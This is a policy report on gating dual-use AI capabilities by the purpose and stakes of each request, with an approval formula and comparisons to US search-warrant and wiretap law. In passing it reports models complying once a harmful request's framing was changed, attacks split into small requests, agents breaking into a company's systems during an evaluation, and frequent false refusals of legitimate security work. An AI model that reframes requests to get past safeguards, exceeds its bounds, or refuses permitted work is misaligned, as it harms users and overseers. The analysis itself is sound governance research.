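# Gating powerful AI capabilities by the stakes of each use

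## What does it mean to gate a capability by its use?

Some abilities of advanced AI systems are as useful to an attacker as to a defender, so the companies that sell these systems have to decide who gets them. A gate is any rule or mechanism that determines whether a request for such an ability succeeds. Gating by use means that the outcome depends on what a particular person wants to do with the ability, why, and what could happen if the stated reason is untrue. Search warrants work roughly this way. Police own battering rams, but they ordinarily need a judge's approval to use one on a particular door.

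Since June 2026, the American AI company Anthropic has sold the same underlying model under two names. Claude Fable is open to every customer and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos has some of those safeguards loosened and is available only to customers who apply and pass vetting. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists the same price for both current versions, $8 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $40 per million of output. The two products differ in what customers are permitted to use the model for, not in its size or capability.

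### Capabilities and thresholds

A capability is a kind of task that an AI system can carry out, such as finding an unknown flaw in a program. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the usual way developers test for capabilities, in which testers give the system a series of tasks and score its success. They may also measure how much better people do at making a dangerous biological agent with the system's help than with an ordinary internet search.

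A capability is dual use when it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. Security work is the clearest example. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) points out that the skill that lets a team find and fix a flaw also lets an intruder exploit it. Biology has dual-use capabilities too. When Anthropic launched the first Fable and Mythos models, it reported a test on adeno-associated viruses, which carry gene therapies into cells. The models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell, using unpublished candidates from the company Dyno Therapeutics. Without special training for the task, they beat models built for work on proteins. Someone designing a dangerous virus would want the same ability, and the prediction would look the same for either use.

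The larger developers have built such tests into safety frameworks, which are published documents that set out the safeguards a company will apply once a model can do certain dangerous things. The level of capability that triggers the safeguards is called a capability threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, lists several. One covers systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then deploy, a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. For these systems, Anthropic promises safeguard classifiers (separate models that scan requests and answers and block the restricted ones), red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break the safeguards), rewards for outsiders who find vulnerabilities, and security controls.

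A higher threshold covers the invention of new weapons. A system crosses this threshold if a well-funded team could use the system in place of a world-leading specialist, and there may be only hundreds of such specialists. Anthropic then plans protections that are at least as strong as those for the lower threshold and cover a wider range of uses.

Both weapons thresholds describe a system and a typical misuser, regardless of who makes a particular request or why. Anthropic labels the column "Capability or usage threshold", and one entry does depend partly on usage. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, where the concern is sabotage by the AI itself. But usage there means a general pattern of deployment, not an individual request.

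OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a similar structure. It defines High capability as the ability to amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability as the ability to open unprecedented ones. OpenAI commits not to deploy a High model until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks, and for a Critical model the safeguards must also cover development. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its unreleased model Astra. It based this finding on internal tests and expert assessments of the model, before Astra had any customers.

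These commitments are looser than they may sound. Anthropic's policy is voluntary, and its first version promised to pause if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace of development. GovAI notes that such frameworks have nonetheless served as a foundation for law in California, New York and the European Union.

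Caputo and colleagues observe that capability tests are relatively simple to run and let a company avoid the harder job of estimating how likely and how severe a harm would be, which helps explain why companies rely on them so heavily. But a test gives only a lower bound on what a system can do, and it doesn't account for what malicious users can do or the conditions they work in. The memo argues for tiers based on expected harm, under which a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance might not. Gating by use applies the same reasoning to each request, rather than to a whole system as those tiers do.

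Developers have been moving partway toward gating capabilities by use for some time. The version history of Anthropic's policy (2026) includes an October 2024 plan to judge potential partners by "their overall trustworthiness and the beneficial nature of their use-case". The current policy allows exemptions from the classifiers for trusted users. So even when a framework starts from what a system can do, applying it requires judging, in some cases, who will use the system and for what purpose.

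### One request, three gates

Whoever runs a gate can ask four separate questions about a request: what the system can do, who is asking, what the request is for, and how much harm would follow if the stated purpose were false.

Capability gating restricts a system for everyone because of what it can do. Identity gating grants a capability to approved people or organisations, whatever they use it for. Use gating grants or refuses a capability according to the purpose, stakes and justification of a particular use. Potential harm mainly affects the standard of proof, so the gatekeeper should want more evidence before believing an applicant when a lie would do more harm.

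Suppose a hospital's security team, testing its own network, asks a model to search the hospital's servers for flaws and then write a working exploit (code that uses a flaw to break in) against the machine that holds the patient records. Suspected flaws often turn out to be harmless, so the team wants to confirm that a flaw is dangerous before taking the records system offline.

Under capability gating, the team gets the same response as a ransomware gang. When Fable launched, its classifiers sent requests they recognised as cybersecurity work to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic informed the user of the switch. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that the older model lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. For the exploit itself, the switch would therefore amount to a refusal. Pure capability gating has the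 merit that users gain nothing by lying about who they are, but it also gives the hospital no benefit for telling the truth.

Under identity gating, the hospital applies once, shows that it is a hospital with a security team, and gets its exploit. It could also get an exploit for its insurer's network or a former employee's home router, because the approval covers the applicant rather than a particular use. Anyone who steals a team member's login gets the same access.

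Use gating would require more of the team. It would have to list the machines it means to test, show that the hospital owns them and that management has authorised the work, explain why a scan alone isn't enough, and give dates. It could then have the exploit for those machines during those weeks, but a request aimed at the insurer would fail. The declared use is the purpose that the applicant states and must then keep to. This arrangement takes a good deal of labour, because somebody has to check the papers and the provider has to notice if the targets change.

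Now suppose the story is false and the "security team" is one person with a grudge. That person has a tool for breaking into a hospital's patient records. If they had lied to get a summary of overdue software updates instead, they could do much less harm. A gatekeeper who weighs stakes might accept a work email address for the summary but require signed authorisation, confirmed by telephone with the hospital, for the exploit.

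In practice the hospital would meet a mixture. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is a trusted access programme, which means it loosens safeguards for vetted users. It has had three tiers since October 2026, described in Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. The Defense tier covers work such as incident response and malware analysis. The Red Team tier adds authorised penetration testing, the industry's term for what the hospital has in mind, and is open only to organisations. The Specialized tier serves a small group authorised to test safety-critical systems such as power grids and flight systems, and Anthropic vets its members together with the US government. Anthropic's help pages say that independent researchers can apply only for the Defense tier.

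Sorting applicants into individuals and organisations is identity gating, while separating malware analysis from penetration testing is a rough form of use gating. The terms of approval add further limits of both kinds. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026) is an email that a customer posted online, so it shows one approval from September and may not match the terms of the newer tiers. Under its terms, the looser safeguards apply only to the uses the customer described, the approval covers only one account, and Anthropic can narrow or revoke it. The scheme also includes capability gating, because a few activities stay blocked even for approved users, among them command-and-control infrastructure, the systems an intruder uses to control hijacked computers.

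Most existing schemes mix the three, so vague claims of "restricted access" are hard to assess. This report uses "warrant-style" more narrowly, for a gate that requires the applicant to give a specific justification, has someone else check it, and limits the permission in scope and time. The approval email partly fits this definition, because the declared uses set the scope. However, it covers an organisation's described line of work, whereas a warrant covers a particular search, and the company that checks the justification also sells the access.

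### Judging whether a gate works

Written rules are easy to compare, but we can learn little from them about enforcement. Three areas of practice provide evidence about both rules and enforcement. Officials were legally required to justify intrusions in advance long before AI companies existed, and some of these legal rules include a necessity test, which requires showing that less intrusive means could not reasonably achieve the aim. Controls on hazardous biology cover pathogens, data and findings that are dual use in the same sense as an AI capability. AI developers' own access programmes provide the most direct evidence, but they are also the newest. Anthropic had run its two cyber schemes for about six months when it merged them in October 2026.

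The same four measures apply to all of this practice, beginning with false approvals, in which a gatekeeper grants a harmful request. Gatekeepers seldom learn of a false approval at the time, because a person who has lied successfully has no reason to report it, so they have to rely on tests instead of a count. One of Anthropic's outside partners sent the first Fable model harmful single-message requests about planning attacks, developing exploits and evading defences, with and without 30 publicly known tricks for getting round safeguards. The model complied with none of them. This is decent evidence that the classifiers stop known tricks in short exchanges. It has little bearing on vetted users, because Anthropic has loosened the classifiers for them and the main danger is a dishonest application.

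A false refusal is the refusal of a legitimate request. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to pick out interesting patterns in the new options for git hooks, small scripts that run automatically when a programmer records a change. The tool blocked the request as a cyber violation and linked to the application for the verification programme. When a gate wrongly refuses defenders, they do less work to find software vulnerabilities. Claims Journal reports that partners with early access to Mythos found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026.

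Anthropic has published figures that resemble a false-refusal rate but are not one. At the June launch, it reported that Fable's safeguards came into play in less than 5% of sessions on average. An average over all sessions can hide a much higher rate for one kind of work. If 40 of every 1,000 sessions involved security work, and the classifiers interrupted 36 of those and no others, the overall rate would be 3.6%, but the rate for security work would be 90%. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic wrote in October that the safeguards on its general models block most cyber work.

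Later improvements are hard to interpret for a related reason. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that medical and biology questions would meet 85% fewer interventions, and that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. These reductions are welcome if the requests now getting through are harmless, but a count of interventions doesn't show whether they are, because a gatekeeper can always reduce false refusals by allowing more false approvals. Anthropic acknowledged in June that the mixture of helpful and destructive uses makes it a major challenge to build safeguards that are both strong and precise.

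A separate failure occurs when the approval was sound but the user breaches its terms, for example if the hospital's team turns its exploit on the insurer. Careful review of applications can't catch this, so the gatekeeper has to keep monitoring use after approval. Anthropic retains all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, in part to detect attacks that span many requests, and the approval email warns customers that monitoring continues.

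Finally, it matters whether outsiders can see the figures. Anthropic supplied the session rate and the reductions in interventions, and chose which of its partner's test results to publish. A gatekeeper may report no breaches because there were none or because nobody looked. Outsiders can tell which only if they know how many applications the gatekeeper approved, how many it refused, and how many approved users it later checked.

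## When should higher stakes demand stronger proof?

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. The question could come from a vaccine researcher or from someone who wants to alter a virus to evade the immune system. Under use gating, the person asking would have to supply evidence of their purpose, but evidence takes time and money to provide and check. How much a gatekeeper should demand depends on how bad it would be to refuse a legitimate user or to help a malicious one.

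### The approval rule

Suppose a legitimate use brings a benefit B, a harmful use costs H in the same units, and q is the chance that a particular request is harmful. Approving the request gains B with probability 1 − q and loses H with probability q. Approval is worthwhile when (1 − q)B is greater than qH, which rearranges to:

q < B/(B + H)

If harm and benefit are equal, the gatekeeper should approve any use that is more likely legitimate than not. If the harm is 999 times the benefit, the gatekeeper should approve the use only when the chance of harm is below 1 in 1,000.

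A gate helps by lowering q. Let p be the share of all requests that are harmful, t the share of legitimate requests that pass the gate, and f the share of harmful requests that pass. The false-refusal rate is then 1 − t, and the false-approval rate is f. Among the requests that pass, the chance of harm is:

q = pf / (pf + (1 − p)t)

Suppose a gate receives a million requests, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful, and passes 90% of the legitimate requests and 5% of the harmful ones. It lets through 899,910 of the 999,900 legitimate requests and 5 of the 100 harmful ones, so q, the harmful share, falls from 100 in a million to about 5.6 in a million. Whether that is low enough depends on H.

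| Harm of a misuse (H) | Highest acceptable q | With no gate (q = 100 in a million) | After passing the gate (q = 5.6 in a million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000B | about 1,000 in a million | approve | approve |
| 100,000B | about 10 in a million | refuse | approve |
| 10,000,000B | about 0.1 in a million | refuse | refuse |

At H = 1,000B, the gate is slightly worse than open access. It stops 95 misuses, which prevents 95,000B of harm, but it also turns away 99,990 legitimate users, who lose 99,990B in total. At 100,000B, the gate is clearly worth having. The five misuses it lets through do 500,000B of harm, against benefits of nearly 900,000B, whereas open access would allow 100 misuses and 10,000,000B of harm. At 10,000,000B, the five misuses do 50,000,000B of harm, so the gatekeeper should refuse everyone. With these error rates, the gate beats both open access and a blanket refusal only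 when H is between about 1,050B and 180,000B.

A better gate would widen that range. q falls as the ratio of t to f rises, and that ratio is 18 in this example. A gate that turned away half of all applicants at random would leave q unchanged. To justify approval at H = 10,000,000B while still passing 90% of legitimate requests, the gate would have to pass fewer than about 9 in every 10,000 harmful ones. Higher stakes demand stronger proof in the sense that when H grows a hundredfold, the evidence has to separate honest applicants from dishonest ones about a hundred times as well.

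### Necessity as extra benefit

The calculation so far assumes that a refused applicant gets nothing. Often the applicant could do most of the job with a less dangerous tool, and then the calculation should count only the extra benefit of the stronger one.

Suppose a safer tool with negligible risk gives 90% of the benefit. The stronger tool then adds only 0.1B, which replaces B in the approval rule. At H = 100,000B, the highest acceptable q drops from about 10 in a million to about 1 in a million. The request that passed the gate at 5.6 in a million now fails, although the applicant is just as trustworthy as before. Any safe substitute that delivers more than about 44% of the benefit would make the request fail. A test of necessity, such as asking the hospital's security team why a scan isn't enough, therefore belongs in the same calculation as the test of honesty.

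In *An Economic Understanding of Search and Seizure Law*, Kerr (2016) criticises American courts for neglecting this step. In one case about wiretapping abroad, a federal appeals court weighed the target's loss of privacy against the general public interest in catching terrorists. Kerr argues that it should have asked how much this particular monitoring advanced that interest. An AI company would make the same mistake if it weighed the risk of one exploit against the value of cybersecurity as a whole. H should likewise include only the harm that the model's help adds, so it shrinks if an attacker can get equivalent help elsewhere.

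### Where the numbers would come from

The figures in the example are invented, and real ones are hard to get. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring t and f. It has 430 tasks built around vulnerable software, each split into three requests: explain a flaw, write a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real), and write an exploit. Explanations counted as safe and exploits as risky, while security experts graded the proofs of concept by how much work an attacker would still have to do. Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request but also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones, so their f was zero and their t was between 0.38 and 0.72. The three open-weight models rarely refused anything, so their t and f were both close to 1.

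The benchmark tests how models respond to requests, not how well anyone vets applicants, so these rates can't be assumed to apply to a gate that checks purposes. The f of zero is also uncertain, because a gate that refuses 430 out of 430 exploit requests could still let through up to 0.7% of similar ones, at 95% confidence. At H = 10,000,000B, that rate would be several times too high.

H is harder to estimate. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that limits on misuse should start from expected harm and proposes a minimum threshold for cyber risk, but acknowledges important uncertainties in the numbers. For biological risk, there are still no expert estimates of how much AI helps at each stage of an attack. Even ranking requests is difficult. In a study by Saebo and colleagues, any two experts grading the same proof of concept disagreed about whether it was safe or risky about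 18% of the time. Still, the grades do seem to reflect real differences in risk. One AI agent produced working exploits for 26 of 27 flaws when given a proof of concept from the most dangerous grade, compared with 15 without it.

Errors of this size matter because, at H = 100,000B, the decision would change from approval to refusal if the true value of p, f or H were twice the estimate.

The values of p and f also change once the gate is in use. Attackers learn which stories work, which raises f. They can split an attack into small requests that each look harmless. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) admit in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* that their method can't solve this problem by judging requests one at a time.

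Delay and paperwork drive away honest users. If half the legitimate applicants give up and all the attackers persist, p roughly doubles, and at H = 100,000B the gate stops being worthwhile. Honest users may also need help at short notice. In July 2026, OpenAI's internal agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Saebo and colleagues report that frontier agents refused critical defensive work during the incident response, and that Hugging Face switched to open-weight models.

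Wybitul partly answers the problem of friction. If a provider demands verification only for requests it would otherwise refuse, legitimate users lose nothing and can gain access by applying. Verification would add friction to requests that models now answer freely, but Wybitul estimates that even a crude system covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. As with Anthropic's session averages, a low overall figure could still mean a heavy burden on one group, in this case virologists.

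### The argument over search warrants

American lawyers have long argued about whether the proof needed for a search should vary with the stakes. The US Constitution's Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and allows warrants only on "probable cause", roughly a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. Welty (2011), in *Probable Cause*, asks whether a magistrate should interpret that standard differently for the kidnapping of a young child and for the counterfeiting of Gucci purses. The Supreme Court usually treats probable cause as a single standard for every crime.

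Lerner (2003), in *The Reasonableness of Probable Cause*, argues that the standard of proof should vary with the stakes. Under his formula, a search is justified when P · V > (1 − P) · C, where P is the chance that it succeeds, V is the social value of preventing or detecting the crime, and C is the privacy cost of searching someone and finding nothing. This is the approval rule with q = 1 − P, V as the benefit and C as the harm. In Lerner's example, police have a 20% chance of finding evidence of tax fraud among a suspect's private papers. A conviction is worth $100,000 and the intrusion costs $50,000, so the expected benefit of $20,000 is less than the expected cost of $40,000. The police would need a chance of more than one in three. For a crime so serious that a conviction was worth $1 million, a 5% chance would be enough.

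Higher stakes can lower or raise the proof that a search requires. A graver crime makes the search more valuable, so it requires less proof, but a more intrusive search does more damage if the suspicion is wrong, so it requires more. When someone asks an AI provider for a dangerous capability, H corresponds to the intrusiveness of the search, so a higher H calls for stronger proof.

Abelson (2025), in *The Fourth Amendment's Hidden Intrusion Doctrine*, argues that more intrusive police actions should require stronger evidence. In 2022, American police arrested Alonzo Sawyer for assaulting a bus driver, based on a facial recognition match and hardly any other investigation. They held him for about a week for an assault he hadn't committed. Under what Abelson calls "graduated probable cause", the match alone might have justified getting Sawyer's phone records but not arresting him. Police with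 weak evidence would have to take a less intrusive step first, which might show them they were mistaken. Abelson argues that the Supreme Court already requires more evidence to search a home than to search a car, though it doesn't admit this.

Lowering the standard for grave crimes is more contentious. Bellin (2011) supports it in *Crime-Severity Distinctions and the Fourth Amendment*, pointing out that the law's stated test is reasonableness, yet it treats an invasive search of a suspected murderer as no more reasonable than the same search of a suspected jaywalker. Lerner's main case is that of Zacarias Moussaoui, whom FBI agents in Minneapolis arrested less than a month before the attacks of September 11, 2001. They suspected that he was planning something with an aircraft, but their headquarters thought the evidence too thin to seek a warrant for his laptop. Lerner would have let the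 gravity of the suspected crime count towards a warrant, and let the agents make up for weak evidence by narrowing the search, for example by having only two agents read the files and barring the use of anything unrelated to terrorism or hijacking. Narrowing also suits use gating, because a permission limited to named machines and dates reduces H and makes lies easier to catch.

Opponents doubt that anyone can rank crimes in a principled way. In a 1949 dissent, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that he would try hard to uphold a roadblock to save a kidnapped child, but not one to catch a bootlegger. Volokh (2004), in *Crime Severity and Constitutional Line-Drawing*, replies that alcohol contributed to about 100,000 American deaths a year, including by his estimate some 10,000 innocent bystanders, and that Jackson's bootlegger was heading for a dry state that may have considered the offence serious.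 The Supreme Court raised a similar difficulty in 1978 when it refused to exempt murder scenes from the warrant requirement, reasoning that the same argument could extend to rape, robbery and burglary. In a later case about a driver without a seatbelt, it declined to bar arrests for trivial offences, largely because officers on the street couldn't be expected to distinguish them from serious ones.

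Slobogin (2012), in *Why Crime Severity Analysis is Not Reasonable*, predicts that courts would keep the present standard for minor crimes and relax it for more serious ones. Bellin hopes instead that courts would protect people suspected of minor crimes more strongly once they no longer feared hampering murder investigations. Slobogin doesn't reject weighing a crime's severity entirely, though. *New and Newer Ways of Thinking About the Fourth Amendment* (Slobogin, 2025) would accept weaker evidence when police are trying to prevent a serious and imminent crime, but would always require probable cause for an intrusive search into a completed crime.

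The objection about ranking matters less for AI providers than for judges. Volokh sees little difficulty in legislatures drawing somewhat arbitrary lines, such as a list of the crimes for which prosecutors may use wiretaps, and a provider can similarly publish a list of restricted tasks. Slobogin's prediction is more troubling. If an important purpose lowers the standard of proof, applicants will describe their purposes as important, and a company that earns money from each approval has a reason to believe them. It would be safer to let H raise the standard freely but let B lower it only when someone independent has confirmed the benefit.

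In his economic analysis, Kerr finds the case for such distinctions strongest when a technique does moderate harm to others, police would often use it for both major and minor crimes, and the rule covers a narrow set of facts. A strict rule for everyone is better when the harm is very high, and a permissive one is better when it is very low. Kerr thinks police stops and frisks are a promising candidate for such distinctions. According to Keenan and Thomas, in *An Offense-Severity Model for Stop-and-Frisks*, the highest courts of Massachusetts and Washington have already adopted part of a severity test for them.

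### What capability gating gets right

Capability gating is simple, and it gives liars nothing to gain. A provider has to test its system, but it doesn't need staff to read applications or have to work out anyone's motives.

Linder and colleagues wrote two versions of a request to search a company's cloud storage for files that looked like passwords or keys and then clear the activity logs. The requested actions were identical, and only the introduction differed. Three frontier models refused one version and carried out the other. A gate that relies on unverified explanations therefore mainly tests whether applicants know what to write.

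Checking the explanations also has two drawbacks that a flat rule avoids. Wybitul concedes that linking real identities to requests creates risks of surveillance and leaks, and that requiring certificates some countries don't issue could shut out legitimate researchers.

Some people would also reject the arithmetic for the worst harms. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that the prohibitions on chemical and biological weapons treat certain risks as intolerable, to be banned instead of managed. On that view, no benefit could justify an approval, however well documented it was. The approval rule often gives the same answer for a different reason. At H = 10,000,000B, it refuses everyone who would pass the gate in the example.

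Linder and colleagues propose a middle option, in which the provider judges each request by its technical content and ignores the stated intent. Three of their five criteria correspond loosely to terms in the model: the harm an attacker could do (H), the benefit to defenders (B), and how often legitimate users make such requests, which bears on p. The other two are how much of an attack the AI would carry out and how much expertise that takes. A provider could use these criteria to refuse the log-clearing request, whatever reason the user gave, and still allow an ordinary code review. But real audits and incident responses occasionally involve the same commands, and the provider can't identify those cases from the content alone.

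### Three tiers of access

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) keeps capability as the main criterion but restricts access gradually, in three tiers. Tier 1, AI for Learning, covers systems that developers have deliberately made less capable. Anyone may use them anonymously, and developers may publish the weights. Tier 2, AI for Exploration, gives researchers, developers and businesses access to stronger systems that are still below the frontier. These users face registration, identity checks and monitoring, which tighten as capability rises. Tier 3 covers the most capable systems, whose weights nobody may publish. Only vetted organisations may use them, through hosted services or formal agreements, and the operator logs their activity and can cut off their access.

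Four measures determine a system's tier: what it can do, how independently it acts, how dangerous its field of use is, and a combination of its intended use and its safety record. The system is assigned the highest tier that any one of them indicates. A moderately capable system could therefore fall in Tier 3 because it can acquire resources or create other agents without supervision.

Access depends on both the purpose for which a developer offers a system, which Toh and Jain call "declared usage", and the purpose an individual applicant states. A system offered for general education is a candidate for Tier 1, one offered for research belongs in Tier 2 at least, and one meant for operating critical infrastructure belongs in Tier 3. Declared usage can only tighten access, because "purpose cannot lower the tier that capability demands", so a developer couldn't escape the controls by labelling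 a powerful hacking model as educational.

The scheme becomes use gating in Tier 3, where the applicant's own purpose matters and access depends on legitimate need, the organisation's responsibility, technical safeguards and the consequences of misuse. Toh and Jain would have regulators set a maximum tolerable risk and allow the broadest access that stays below it. That calculation leaves out benefit, so a vaccine programme would get no more leeway than a minor convenience. It also has no necessity test. The hospital's security team would know it had to identify itself and accept logging, but Toh and Jain don't specify how strong its evidence of need would have to be before it got the exploit.

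## How do search and wiretap warrants work, and how closely are they checked?

An American police officer seeking a warrant to search a home knows in advance what sort of evidence to supply and who will judge it. The Fourth Amendment requires a sworn statement, probable cause, and a precise description of the place to search and the things to seize. Federal law adds more requirements for wiretaps, including a necessity test. Researchers have measured how carefully judges apply both procedures.

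### From sworn statement to search

The officer starts by writing an affidavit, a statement of facts made under oath. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) describes how officers do this online in Utah. The officer picks a template and fills in the place, the items, the evidence and a summary of their own qualifications, known as the "hero statement". In some districts a prosecutor usually reads the draft before it goes to a judge.

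The facts must establish probable cause, a standard the Supreme Court has declined to define as a numerical probability. In a 1982 survey, 166 judges gave figures ranging from 10% to 90%, with an average of about 45%. In a 2016 survey of 124 judges, the average was just under 50%. A judge who applies the standard correctly may therefore approve many searches that find nothing.

Particularity is the requirement that an authorisation name exactly what it covers, which limits a search to what the evidence supports. If police have probable cause to look only for a large stolen television, the warrant can't let them open drawers too small to hold it. Without this rule, police with good evidence about one object could search everything in the house.

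A judge or magistrate then decides. Justice Robert Jackson gave the classic reason in 1948, writing that a "neutral and detached magistrate" should weigh the evidence because the officer is competing to catch criminals. The judge can refuse or narrow the warrant, but hears only one side because warning the target would give them time to hide the evidence. Nobody present has the job of arguing for a refusal.

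If the judge approves, the officer carries out the search within the limits of the warrant. In Utah, the search must take place during the day unless the affidavit gives good reason to search at night. Afterwards the officer files a return, a report to the court on what the search produced. Judges could use returns to learn how often their approvals turn out well, but those who spoke to de Figueiredo and colleagues knew of no system that encouraged them to do so.

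The main remedy for an unlawful search is exclusion, which means prosecutors can't use the evidence at trial. The Supreme Court imposed this rule on federal courts in 1914 and on state courts in 1961. Since 1984, it has let prosecutors use evidence that officers gathered in good faith under a warrant later found invalid. That exception makes the judge's decision to issue a warrant more important, because a later court might not exclude the evidence even if that decision was wrong.

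Courts also rarely exclude evidence. An older study of 7,500 criminal cases in nine counties found that defendants tried to suppress physical evidence in fewer than 5% of cases and succeeded in 0.69%. People the police search but never charge have no trial at which to ask for exclusion. They can sue for damages, but few do, and the judge who approved the search is immune.

### What a wiretap order adds

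Congress set the wiretap rules in 1968, in a law usually called Title III. A year earlier, the Supreme Court had struck down a New York statute that let police tap telephones for any crime without showing probable cause. Granick, Toomey and colleagues (2019), in *Mission Creep and Wiretap Act 'Super Warrants'*, describe Title III as a compromise between a total ban and lax limits. Most of them work for the American Civil Liberties Union or the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaign against intrusive surveillance.

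Under the U.S. Code's *18 USC 2516*, a senior Justice Department official must approve a federal wiretap application before it goes to a judge. For telephone calls and spoken conversations, the suspected crime must also appear on a list in the statute, as the Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 28 Electronic Surveillance Title III Applications* explains.

The U.S. Code's *Procedure for interception of wire, oral, or electronic communications*, section 2518 of Title 18, governs wiretap applications. The applicant must swear to the details of the offence, the telephone line or place to monitor, the kind of conversation sought and, if known, the suspect's identity. The application must also disclose earlier requests involving the same people or places and how judges ruled on them, so an agent can't hide one judge's refusal from another.

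A wiretap application must also pass a necessity test. The applicant must explain whether investigators have tried other methods and failed, or why those methods would probably fail or be too dangerous, and the judge must independently reach the same conclusion. The judge must also find probable cause to believe that someone is committing a listed crime, that the wiretap will capture conversations about it, and normally that the suspect uses the line or the line is connected with the crime.

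A wiretap order lasts no longer than 30 days and ends sooner if investigators get what they need. To extend it, they must apply again and report their results so far, or explain why they have none. While listening, they must limit how much unrelated conversation they intercept, which is called minimisation. In an emergency, specially designated officers may start without an order, but someone must apply for one within 48 hours. If the judge refuses, the recordings count as illegally obtained.

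Under the statute, the recordings also go to the judge, who seals them, and they must be kept for at least ten years. The judge must have the people named in the order notified within 90 days after the wiretap ends, but can postpone this for good cause. Anyone whose calls the government intercepted unlawfully can ask a court to suppress them as evidence. For electronic communications such as emails and text messages, the statute offers no such remedy unless the breach also violated the Constitution.

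### How courts treat the necessity test

This procedure is demanding on paper, and lawyers often call a wiretap order a "super warrant", but Granick and colleagues argue that the necessity test is much weaker in practice. The Supreme Court said in 1974 that the test was meant to prevent wiretapping where traditional techniques would suffice. Federal appeals courts have since held that investigators needn't exhaust every alternative. One described the government's burden as "not great", and another was satisfied if investigators had seriously considered other techniques and told the judge why they expected them to be inadequate.

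On this reading, the necessity requirement is mainly a duty to give reasons. The standard reasons are that informants may be afraid to testify, suspects may notice surveillance, and a search may alert the rest of the gang. These reasons apply to nearly every drug investigation, so an agent can easily copy them from one application to the next.

Courts do sometimes reject wiretap evidence because the application was flawed. In *United States v. Blackmon* (2001), the federal appeals court for the western states ordered wiretap evidence suppressed because agents had largely reused an application for another suspect's telephone, including statements that didn't fit the new target. The remaining statements would have applied to most drug cases. In *United States v. Rice* (2007), the appeals court that had asked only for serious consideration of alternatives upheld suppression because the affidavit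 gave a misleading picture of the surveillance that agents had tried. Courts can therefore reject generic or untrue reasons even under a lenient necessity test, provided that a defence lawyer later examines the application closely.

Two other limits have loosened. The 1968 list had 24 categories of crime, nearly all clearly related to national security or organised crime. By 2018 Congress had amended the list 31 times, and it included crimes such as mail fraud and false statements in passport applications. The Supreme Court has also been lenient about minimisation. In one case agents intercepted virtually all of a suspect's calls, though only 40% concerned the crime, and the Court refused to suppress the evidence.

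Members of an official commission that reviewed Title III in 1976 disagreed about its effects. The majority concluded that the procedure had effectively minimised invasions of privacy. A substantial minority thought that legal wiretapping had discouraged investigators from using traditional methods, which the necessity test was supposed to prevent.

### The wiretap record

Congress requires annual figures on wiretaps, which makes this gate easier to judge. The U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* counts 1,735 authorised wiretaps, 873 from federal judges and 862 from state judges. The total was 24% lower than in 2024, partly because the Drug Enforcement Administration had cleared a backlog of cases the year before. The total excludes foreign-intelligence surveillance, which comes under a separate law.

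Drugs were the most serious suspected offence in 51% of the applications. Judges also granted 1,242 extensions, and the average wiretap ran for 47 days. The longest, in a California drug investigation, was extended ten times and lasted 330 days. The 30-day limit therefore sets how often a judge reviews a wiretap, which can continue for most of a year if the judge keeps approving extensions.

A single wiretap order can cover a large volume of communication. Investigators intercepted 315,815 messages in one 98-day drug investigation in Massachusetts. The average number of communications intercepted per wiretap rose from 658 in 1977 to 5,989 in 2017, according to Granick and colleagues, partly because people now send many short messages. Even an order that specifies a single telephone can expose much of its owner's life.

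By the end of 2025, that year's wiretaps had led to 5,633 arrests and 503 convictions. The number of convictions is low mostly because trials often take place in later years. In 2025, officials also reported 1,217 convictions from earlier years' wiretaps. The number of arrests doesn't measure how many wiretaps succeeded, since one Florida court circuit accounted for 869 of the arrests.

The text of the 2025 report doesn't give the number of refusals, but *Title III Wiretap Orders*, from the American campaign group the Electronic Privacy Information Center, lists 73,006 authorisations and 44 refusals from 1968 to 2018, or about one refusal in every 1,660 decisions. Judges never refused more than five in a year. In 2015, the busiest year in the table, they authorised 4,148 and refused none. The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* (2016)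 called this "an overwhelming deference to law enforcement".

Even these public figures have gaps. In the 2025 report, the courts had no matching data from prosecutors for 329 (19%) of the wiretaps that judges authorised. Granick and colleagues also cite four telephone companies that together reported carrying out three times as many wiretaps as the official total. Orders that cover several lines may explain some of the difference, but it is still large enough to matter.

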